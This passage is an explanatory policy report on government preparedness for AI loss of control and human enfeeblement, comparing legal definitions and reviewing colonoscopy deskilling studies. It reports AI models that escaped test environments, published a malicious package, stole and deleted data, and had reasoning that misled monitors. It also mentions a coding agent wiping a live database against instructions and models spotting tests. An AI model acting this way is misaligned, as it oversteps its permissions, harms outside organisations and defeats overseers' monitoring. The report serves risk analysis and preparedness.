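# How governments can prepare for long-range AI risks: loss of control, human enfeeblement and AI-run economies

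## How governments plan for dangers that have not yet appeared

Governments have long planned for dangers that have not yet appeared by scanning for early signs of change, writing out alternative futures, rehearsing emergencies and keeping registers of national risks. Some have begun to apply these methods to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their concerns include three outcomes that no society has lived through: AI systems that nobody can control, people who can no longer manage without AI, and economies that run with little human involvement.

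This work is generally called foresight, the organised study of several possible futures to improve decisions today. In *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, distinguishes foresight from forecasting. Forecasters look for the single correct version of the future, while foresight considers several plausible versions because each may expose a different weakness in a policy. Some states have made foresight a permanent part of government. The OECD describes how Finland's prime minister's office reports to a parliamentary Committee for the Future at least once a term, and how Singapore posts officials to a central foresight unit, then moves them to other departments to spread the skill.

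### Forecasts, contingency plans and scenarios

Flood planning in England shows how the basic tools differ. A forecast estimates what may happen and how likely it is. The Flood Forecasting Centre issues a daily *Flood Guidance Statement* covering the next five days, which gives each local authority area in England and Wales a colour based on four levels of likelihood and four of impact. The colour alone can mislead, because yellow may mean that minor flooding is probable or that severe flooding is possible but not expected, and a council would respond differently in each case. Forecasters also present a reasonable worst case, the upper range of what they think may occur, so floods often turn out milder than the statement indicates.

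A contingency plan sets out who does what if a particular event happens. The UK government's *Developing a multi-agency flood plan* (2020) advises local partnerships of police, councils, health services and others to agree what will activate their plan, such as an amber forecast or a set water level, and what each body will do once it is active. It also advises them to record details such as the coordination centre's postcode and who holds the keys. Such a plan does not need to include the likelihood of a flood, because a forecast or water level activates it.

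Planners need scenarios to decide how high London's river walls should stand in 2080. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test plans, and it carries no probability unless one is stated. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the long-range flood plan for London and the estuary, explains how the plan allows for a range of climate futures. It sets out several "pathways", each a sequence of works and decisions, and a framework for switching between them as projections change. Under the original plan, the agency deals with most of the uncertainty by changing the dates by which the defences must reach their planned heights, rather than the heights themselves.

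The Thames plan is close to what this field calls an anticipatory strategy, a plan that officials make before a danger is visible, stating what to watch, what to do now and what to do if given signs appear. The match is not exact because the rise in sea level was already visible in the records. The things to watch include signposts, which are events or measures that planners choose in advance to show which future is approaching. One signpost on the Thames is how often the Thames Barrier, which shields central London from storm tides, has to close. Maintenance suffers above an average of about fifty closures a year, so the date when closures look likely to pass that figure helps to determine when the walls upstream must be higher.

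*Anticipatory Governance* (2026), a draft diagram by the McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank, compares an anticipatory strategy with the familiar alternative. On the anticipatory route, officials explore an early sign, agree a strategy and review it against new evidence. On the other, they scramble for policy once the issue makes headlines, while the risks combine and multiply. The diagram illustrates an argument and does not show how often the anticipatory route succeeds.

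### Kinds of risk, and deep uncertainty

Emergency planners distinguish between acute and chronic risks. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack, while a chronic risk is a lasting condition that wears down a society over years. The UK government uses the terms this way in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and resistance to antimicrobial drugs. According to the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more severe, as when drug resistance worsens an outbreak of disease.

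A systemic risk arises from, or spreads through, the connections between parts of a society. A national power cut is an example, because water, communications and transport fail along with the electricity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, uses "systemic" for one of three families of AI risk. It places effects on jobs and human autonomy in that family, and loss of control in a separate family of malfunctions. The division is convenient for sorting evidence, but a malfunction in a system that many institutions depend on could spread the way a power cut does.

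An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which British officials use to test policy, warns of "serious, potentially even existential harms" from AI if governments do not intervene. A gradual loss of people's influence over their own societies would also count as existential, even without a sudden catastrophe, if they could never recover it.

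Planning for these dangers differs from ordinary risk management because of deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the full list of outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, adds that they may also disagree about how the system in question works and how much weight each outcome deserves. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that experts who offer predictions under these conditions can damage trust and get in the way of good decisions. The Government Office for Science holds that collecting more data cannot resolve such uncertainty, but that seems too strong for AI. Testing can settle some questions, such as whether a given model can carry out a given cyberattack, but not how governments, firms and voters will behave once many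 such models are in use.

### What AI agents can do

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with little human intervention. Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent asked to repair a piece of software can open the files, form a plan, change the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again.

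Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. It can arise because developers train modern systems to score well against examples or some measure of success, and the measure may miss part of what they wanted. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* gives the example of a system that reviews job applications. If it learns from past hiring records, it may repeat the discrimination in them. It would then perform well by the measure in use, even though the employer never asked it to discriminate. A person who checks the shortlist can catch the problem, but an agent with a slightly wrong aim may act for hours between checks, which gives it much longer to do damage.

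The tasks that AI systems can complete unattended have quickly become longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that the best models complete on about half of their attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's figure rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. The measure covers only software engineering and allows the model to fail half the time, so it does not show that an agent could take over a twelve-hour shift in a hospital or a ministry.

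Results from the Remote Labor Index, which covers a wider range of work, point in the same direction. The index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 the American developer Anthropic reported, in *Claude Fable 5.2*, that its new model scored 41.3%, while the other models scored in the same table reached roughly 18 to 21%. The leading score rose about sixteenfold in about a year, but the best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects.

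### Three outcomes that strain ordinary planning

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is a working definition, which the next section compares with others. Enfeeblement means that people or institutions, by relying on AI, lose abilities they would need to manage, judge or correct it. An AI-run economy is one in which AI systems do most of the producing, trading and deciding, so that it could continue with little human labour or judgement. Government analysts have raised all three concerns. The Government Office for Science names AI systems outside human control and human dependence on AI among the possible sources of significant harm, and in one of its scenarios for 2030 people are "out of the loop" for most tasks.

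The standard method of risk assessment multiplies likelihood by impact, or plots one against the other, so it needs a sound estimate of likelihood. Engineers can make one for floods because they have long records of water levels. The Thames Barrier protects central London against a storm tide with a one in a thousand chance of occurring in any year, and the Environment Agency cites sea levels at Southend from 1911 onwards. Nobody has comparable records for loss of control or an AI-run economy. Experts can still offer probabilities, but these rest on judgements about how the technology and its users will behave, and there are no past frequencies to check them against. The UK government had this difficulty with chronic risks in general. In its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, it judged the usual probabilistic scoring less effective for systemic and enduring risks, and relied instead on futures workshops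 and maps of how risks interact.

Measuring AI risks is also harder than measuring sea level, which is the same whether or not anyone is reading the gauge. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

AI can also change a great deal between scheduled reviews. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes checking the estuary's indicators every five years and updating the plan every ten. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models to a mass public, is four years old, which is less than the gap between two of those checks. UK officials built their first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026, after rewriting all the underlying evidence.

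Finally, the harm may come as a single event or gradually, and governments organise differently for each. Loss of control might begin with an incident that calls for an emergency response within hours. Enfeeblement would have no such starting point, because each hospital, court or tax office could make a sensible decision to hand one more task to an AI system, and might lose the ability to work without it before anyone thought to check. The UK government assesses the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, and of malicious acts over the next two. Both periods are too short for assessing a loss that develops over fifteen years.

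Governments can partly prepare for unfamiliar threats through ordinary emergency planning, which addresses consequences whatever their cause. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a rogue program cut the supply. Such preparation would help if loss of control over AI led to a blackout or a wave of cyberattacks. It does little to prevent a gradual drift into reliance on AI, which could make the preparation less effective, since a workforce that had forgotten how to run essential services by hand would cope worse with a blackout.

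### The planning cycle

The methods in later sections fit into a cycle. In *Futures & Foresight*, the OECD divides foresight into perceiving change, making sense of it and acting on it, and stresses that these form a continuous process in which each informs the others. The work can be divided more finely into noticing, imagining, rehearsing, deciding and revising.

Noticing depends on horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change that could matter to policy later. Much of what scanners collect is weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that might become important. The Government Office for Science, in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, says these signals start as background noise and may gain meaning only when connected with other information. For example, a report from one clinic that its staff cannot work when an AI tool fails is an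 anecdote, but the same report from forty clinics would be a reason to measure how far skills have declined.

Officials then consider where the signals might lead, usually by writing several scenarios that differ on the most important points. They do this to find the assumptions behind a policy. For example, a retraining scheme may depend on displaced workers finding other jobs that people still do better than machines, and a scenario in which few such jobs remain reveals that assumption.

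Rehearsals test people and plans before a real crisis. In a tabletop exercise, participants take official roles and respond to an invented crisis. They may discover, for example, that two agencies are each waiting for the other to order a shutdown. A different kind of trial, which the OECD calls wind-tunnelling, suits slow changes. A team works through how an existing policy would perform in each of several possible futures.

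The cycle stalls most easily when governments have to decide what to do now, what to postpone, and which signpost should prompt them to take the postponed steps. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Even good analysis does not guarantee a decision. The OECD reports an "impact gap" between the foresight governments produce and how much they use it, which it attributes partly to weak support from senior decision-makers and partly to aversion to uncertainty.

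The final step is to revise the plan, and the Thames again provides an example. In its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the Environment Agency brought forward the deadline for choosing the Barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval, and the deadline for raising the defences upstream from 2065 to 2050. The agency could move those dates by a decade or more and still have years left to act. A plan for AI would need much more frequent reviews, or reviews that begin when a signpost is reached rather than on a set date.

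## What counts as loss of control

Officials have to agree on what loss of control means before they can choose a warning sign for it. RAND studied emergency preparedness for such incidents at the British government's request. In July 2025 it recommended that governments and developers adopt a clear, shared definition, according to the House of Lords Library. They have not yet done so. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner's study of how to detect loss of control from public information, calls the term "poorly defined to date".

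Older industries offer little help in defining loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for an existing definition to use in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, but found that regulators use the phrase differently. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, while in the nuclear industry it can mean that a radioactive source has gone missing.

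### Definitions in laws and official reports

The previous section's working definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether a case would count if recovery was possible but ruinous. Under the new wording it does. Officials may still encounter the older phrase, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps it.

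The Safety Report's definition sets no minimum harm and does not mention intent. However, Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human oversight. They think this would require a system with both the capability to undermine control and a propensity to use that capability, deployed in a way that gives it access and opportunity. They treat passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control lapses, mostly as a question of human autonomy.

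The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, uses a much broader definition. It refers to risks from people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording covers brief losses, sets no minimum harm and doesn't require the model to intend anything. Its scope depends heavily on how strictly "reliably" is read. Stix and colleagues argue that a system that cheats on a test already fits, and they mention a coding system that wiped a live database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Neither case would meet the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily. However, the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which suggests that its drafters had larger failures in mind.

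California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, focuses on the harm that loss of control causes. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" among the "critical safety incidents". A single injury is enough, even if people can regain control and the model intended no harm. The clause gives no test for when control has been lost. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) use the same phrase for harm on a far larger scale, listing loss of control with biological attacks among catastrophic risks.

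The broadest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. The bill lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as loss of control, including breaking a rule that the operators set, working beyond the scope they intended and subverting a shutdown mechanism. Read literally, it would cover a customer-service chatbot that promised a refund against company policy. The definition applies even if the operators could regain control. Some items, such as pursuing different goals, suggest intent, but others do not. Only the last item, a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm to humanity.

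Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most definitions do not say what control is. Control cannot mean exact obedience, because no system can carry out the order "Disobey me", an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats. For emergency planning, control might mean the ability to stop or correct a system. But people who do not know that anything needs stopping can make little use of that ability, and the definitions above do not say whether such people still have control.

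### Malfunction, misuse and refusal

When an AI system malfunctions, its operators can usually stop it and repair it. The Safety Report treats most such failures as reliability problems. But a malfunction can still lead to loss of control. Stix and colleagues argue that misalignment is only one possible trigger, and that a system with enough access to critical services could fail disastrously even if its aims exactly matched its developers' aims.

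Misuse means that a person directs an AI system to do harm. A criminal who uses an agent to rob a bank still controls the agent, so the police can deal with the crime by dealing with him. The distinction is less clear when someone sets a system free on purpose. Bengio and colleagues note that people might do this out of malice or because they think humans should have less control over AI, and the *Singapore Consensus* counts the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as a route to loss of control. Under the Safety Report's wording, such a release becomes loss of control once nobody, including the person who released the system, can regain control of it.

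The Safety Report's phrase "outside of anyone's control" also excludes the theft of an AI system if the thief can control the stolen copy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) instead defines loss of control as the human operator no longer being able to prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. A developer might be in that position after a theft, even though the thief could easily direct the copy. The distinction matters because police would need to find the thief, whereas a system that nobody directs would call for a technical response.

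A company that can switch a system off but chooses not to has not lost control of it. The government then has a problem of law and enforcement. A company that says a shutdown would be ruinous is harder to classify, because the Safety Report does not specify who must bear the "extremely costly" recovery. Losing a year's revenue might destroy a developer and hardly affect anyone else. If that loss counted, almost any profitable system would be close to qualifying, so officials would do better to count only costs to the public. Competition can also leave every firm in an industry able to switch off its own systems but unwilling to go first. That is close to passive loss of control, which the House of Lords Library attributes partly to competitive pressure.

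### Degrees and conditions

Stix and colleagues tried to make the term "loss of control" usable by sorting cases by degree. They reviewed 130 works and picked out the passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept any that met at least one of four definitions, including the ones in the Safety Report's 2025 edition, the EU Code and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate what the outcome would cost.

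They placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes midway without standing the fallen ones up again. They used economic cost to stand for both, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A tenfold rise in cost therefore adds nearly seven points. The researchers divided the graph into three bands:

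- **Deviation** covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion, a score of 62, and that people can contain fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of the greatest severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

The 12 scenarios range in cost from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of them end in extinction. Even the least costly scores about 71, so none falls in the deviation band. The literature on concrete scenarios therefore doesn't cover the small incidents that officials are most likely to meet first.

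The researchers also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so all 12 points lie on one straight line and the graph's second axis adds no information. They defend this as roughly right for these scenarios and invite others to refine it. Using one estimate would fail for an AI system that had spread too far to be recalled but had so far done little damage, because the loss of control would be very persistent but barely severe.

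The $1.4 billion threshold is debatable too. Stix and colleagues took the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government assessment set for a national-level cyberattack on data and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment set a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid could therefore count as a national-level event under the government's assessment but only as a deviation under Apollo's threshold.

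Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the Safety Report's definition and divides it according to what a government could do. If regaining control is extremely costly, the government needs a plan for responding. If it is impossible, only earlier precautions could have helped. People might still survive in that case, but with no say over their future. Some cases could move from impossible to extremely costly, for example if power stations kept a physical shutdown that no software could override.

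Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In adversarial loss of control, a system intentionally works against human control and may adapt to each countermeasure. Accidental loss of control arises from how people and systems are connected. For example, several AI systems might interact faster than anyone could intervene, or people might become too dependent on AI to switch it off. The distinction affects the response because an automatic cut-out may end an accidental loss of control, but an adversarial system could plan around it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the categories can overlap and does not explain how officials would tell them apart during an incident.

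Whittlestone and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set out conditions for loss of control in *Misalignment, incorrigibility, and empowerment* (2026), which Gruetzemacher cites. Misalignment is the mismatch of aims described earlier, incorrigibility is resistance to correction, and empowerment is having the power to affect the world. People can fix a misaligned system that accepts correction, and an incorrigible system with no access to anything important can do little damage. A powerful system that shares its developers' aims but resists all correction is harder to classify. It would seem not to meet the misalignment condition, yet people could not change its course if they later changed their minds.

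*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses a similar set of factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to keep going despite monitoring and intervention. It breaks these into 13 aspects that researchers can measure separately. Its capability factor covers what the model itself can do, such as acting without supervision or carrying out cyberattacks. Empowerment can also come from people, as when a utility connects a system with fairly modest capabilities to its grid, so a test of the model alone could miss it.

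### Testing the definitions on two cases

Between July and September 2026, AI developers disclosed that models under test had entered real computer systems. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three more cases. In September, a fuller assessment from Anthropic added a fourth case from January, which the company had found only in August.

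All four of Anthropic's cases happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list the systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released products.

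Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, registering an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and publishing three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped when it realised they were real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

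In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to evade oversight, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. A separate incident suggests that the configuration error was not the whole problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

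Another way to test the definitions is to imagine an AI system that balances a region's electricity supply and starts to ignore its operators. It has harmed nobody so far, but engineers can stop it only by cutting power to the whole region, including its hospitals.

| Definition or scheme | Anthropic's four cases | The electricity system |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No: the models did not resist their operators | Yes: regaining control is extremely costly |
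| EU Code of Practice | Arguably: nobody was reliably directing the models | Yes: operators cannot direct it |
| SB 53, loss-of-control clause | No: Anthropic described no death or injury | Only once somebody is hurt |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes: the models went beyond the intended scope | Yes: it ignores instructions |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation, until it causes costly harm |
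| Gruetzemacher | Outside the scheme | Extremely costly; the cause is unknown |
| Whittlestone and Hobbs | Misaligned, with some power, but not shown to be incorrigible | All three conditions, if its aims differ from its operators' |

Both models arguably meet the EU Code's definition, but Mythos 5 is the stronger example of a model that people could not reliably direct. Anthropic re-ran parts of the incidents and changed the evidence each model saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw more clues that it had no authorisation, so clearer instructions might have been enough to direct it. Mythos 5 behaved much as before when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

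Whether Anthropic had control during the January incident depends on how one answers the question Chin and colleagues raise. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company lost the ability to stop the system. But nobody found out about the incident for about seven months, so if control also requires noticing in time, Anthropic lacked it for the entire run.

The incidents are also a reason not to require intent in a definition of loss of control. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had tried to hide what it was doing. But when the company tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The effect was much the same as if the model had deceived them deliberately. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made a similar point in October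 2025 when he said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could still cause it.

Whether the electricity case counts as loss of control depends on small differences in wording. The Safety Report's 2025 definition might have excluded it, since there is a clear path to regaining control, even though taking that path would do harm. SB 53's loss-of-control clause does not apply while the system runs and nobody is hurt. If officials cut the power and patients die, the clause may apply, but lawyers could argue over whether the loss of control or the shutdown caused the deaths. Apollo's scale has a related weakness, because it measures the harm the system causes but not the harm caused by stopping it.

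Suppose instead that the electricity system followed every instruction, but nobody remembered how to run the grid without it. The operators could still direct it, so neither the Hawley-Blumenthal bill nor the EU Code would clearly apply. Gruetzemacher, however, would count extreme dependence as a form of accidental loss of control.

### Broad and narrow thresholds

If the definition of loss of control covers every broken rule, officials will receive a flood of trivial reports, and Stix and colleagues warn that "crying wolf" could make people dismiss the whole risk as speculative. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and this first pass flagged 9.2 million. A closer review by Claude found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else of similar severity. Although the scan was not looking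 for loss of control as such, a government that collected every instance of an AI system exceeding its instructions would have a similar sorting problem.

A narrow definition may delay the response until it is too late. A case meets the Safety Report's definition only once regaining control has become extremely costly, when easier remedies are no longer available. In the electricity example, the best time to act was before the utility gave the system control that nobody could take back, and the next best was when the system first ignored an instruction. An emergency plan that relied on the Safety Report's definition, or on SB 53's requirement of an injury, might not take effect at either point.

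Graded scales for loss of control are better suited to planning than the single threshold mainly used in early writing on AI safety, which treated a system as either under human control or not. *Signals in the Noise* describes a scale from the Institute for Security and Technology with warning levels from 0 to 5. With such a scale, officials could record and investigate minor cases using a broad definition like the EU Code's, and reserve emergency powers for cases that meet the Safety Report's narrower definition.

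The levels in between would need thresholds that someone can observe in time to act. Apollo's cost thresholds are a poor choice because the full cost of an event becomes clear only afterwards. The conditions that Whittlestone and Hobbs propose are more practical because they can be checked before anything goes wrong. Testers can check whether a system accepts correction, and a utility can check what it has connected the system to. Even with a good scale, someone has to find the incidents. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed the transcripts that contained the January incident, and the company found them in August while gathering material for outside investigators.

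## What counts as human enfeeblement

Engineers who can direct an AI-run power grid but have forgotten how to run it without AI are better described as "enfeebled" than as having lost control. They still have control by most of the definitions in the previous section.

The idea is older than electronic computers. In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and rely on a giant machine for everything they need. Nobody understands the whole machine, so nobody can repair it when it starts to fail, and most people get used to the faults until it stops. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses the story in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping AI under human control. He argues that civilisation has lasted because each generation had to teach the next how to run it. If machines can both store that knowledge and act on it, people have much less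 reason to spend years learning it.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards from advanced AI. In its scenario, organisations hand control to AI to keep up with a faster world, displaced workers struggle to return to their industries, and people then have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills. Humanity eventually "loses the ability to self-govern and becomes completely dependent on machines", as in the film *WALL-E*. The quoted passage describes only the final stage, and a government would want to recognise enfeeblement much earlier.

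### Three tests

An institution or a society is enfeebled if it meets three tests:

1. It has lost an ability through relying on AI.
2. It needs that ability to manage, judge or correct AI.
3. It cannot rebuild the ability before the lack of it does serious harm.

The last test compares the time needed to relearn a skill with the time an institution can cope without it. If retraining staff takes six months, a tax office that can leave assessments unchecked for a year is not enfeebled, but an air traffic control centre is, because it cannot cope without the skill for even six minutes.

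An institution can lose an ability even if none of its staff do. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy of a skill the learner previously had. A young doctor who has always worked with AI may never have learned the skill, a problem some medical researchers call "never-skilling". The hospital still loses the skill once its older doctors retire.

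The tests separate enfeeblement from convenience and ordinary deskilling. Someone who lets an AI system book their train tickets for convenience can still book them unaided. Ordinary deskilling does remove a skill, but usually one that nobody needs for overseeing AI or that people could relearn in time.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People with this bias may still have the skill but not use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The effect can be large even among specialists. According to the review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a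 supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions. One way to tell automation bias from deskilling is to take the AI away. If performance recovers at once, the skill was still there. However, automation bias can lead to deskilling, because doctors who leave decisions to the AI get less practice.

People can also lose political power without losing any skill if they understand an AI system but have no say in how others use it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published risks, similarly lists over-reliance separately from loss of human agency.

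Some failures to oversee AI involve no loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require. If they never could, they have not been enfeebled, and restoring old skills would not solve the problem.

### Calculators, satnavs, autopilots and budgets

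| Case | Have people lost an ability? | Do they need it to manage or correct the machine? | Would rebuilding it take too long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculators | Some are slower at long division | Rarely: a rough estimate exposes most errors | No |
| Satellite navigation | Probably, among habitual users | Rarely: drivers can read road signs | Not for most drivers |
| Pilots on autopilot | They may, without regular practice | Yes: they must take over if it fails | Yes: they may have seconds |
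| Ministry that cannot draft or check a budget | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Calculators and satellite navigation are mostly cases of ordinary deskilling. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. That is mainly an inconvenience for a driver, but it would be much closer to enfeeblement if an ambulance service's crews could not find an address during a satellite outage.

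Pilots fit the description better. They need to fly by hand when the autopilot cannot handle the situation, and they cannot relearn that skill during the flight. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while depriving them of the practice those tasks require. Aviation deals with this through recurrent training in manual flying, which aims to keep pilots from losing the skill.

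A finance ministry might have an AI system draft the budget and officials approve it. If the officials can no longer draft or check a budget themselves, they would not notice an error in the revenue forecast. They might also be unable to rebuild those skills before the legislature's deadline, since training a good analyst could take years. The ministry might still escape enfeeblement if it could borrow people from an audit office or a university, so whether it counts as enfeebled depends on the skills left in the country as well as those in the ministry.

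A ministry is not enfeebled if its officials can no longer draft a budget but can still check one. It is less clear how long they could keep checking budgets if they never drafted them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* distinguishes knowing what one wants, which does not obviously fade when people delegate work, from being able to verify a result, which probably does. A minister could still want a smaller deficit but have nobody who could tell whether the budget would achieve it.

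### Do professionals lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to help find adenomas. Because the centres then used it on some days but not others, the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

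The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, not by 6% as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, called the result a surprise and suspected over-reliance on AI.

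The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the centres' workload had also grown. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this extra work could explain the result. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits, which would be much easier to reverse.

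The detection rate on days with AI is also hard to interpret. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have come to contribute less even when using AI, but a change in patients or workload could produce the same pattern.

A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate was 36.3%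 after its removal, but this was no real improvement on their original rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The Norwegian trial is the stronger of the two because the researchers planned it in advance to answer this question and included more colonoscopies. But it cannot rule out a modest loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to roughly 23%. The studies used different AI products and measures, and the Polish doctors were still alternating between days with AI and days without it. Neither study measured how quickly doctors who had lost the skill could regain it.

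Evidence from the rest of medicine is also thin. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of doctors' diagnoses. Sánchez found that the evidence of harm from relying on AI came from single studies or ones with weak designs, and concluded that these studies could not establish how large or lasting the effects were.

### Learning with AI

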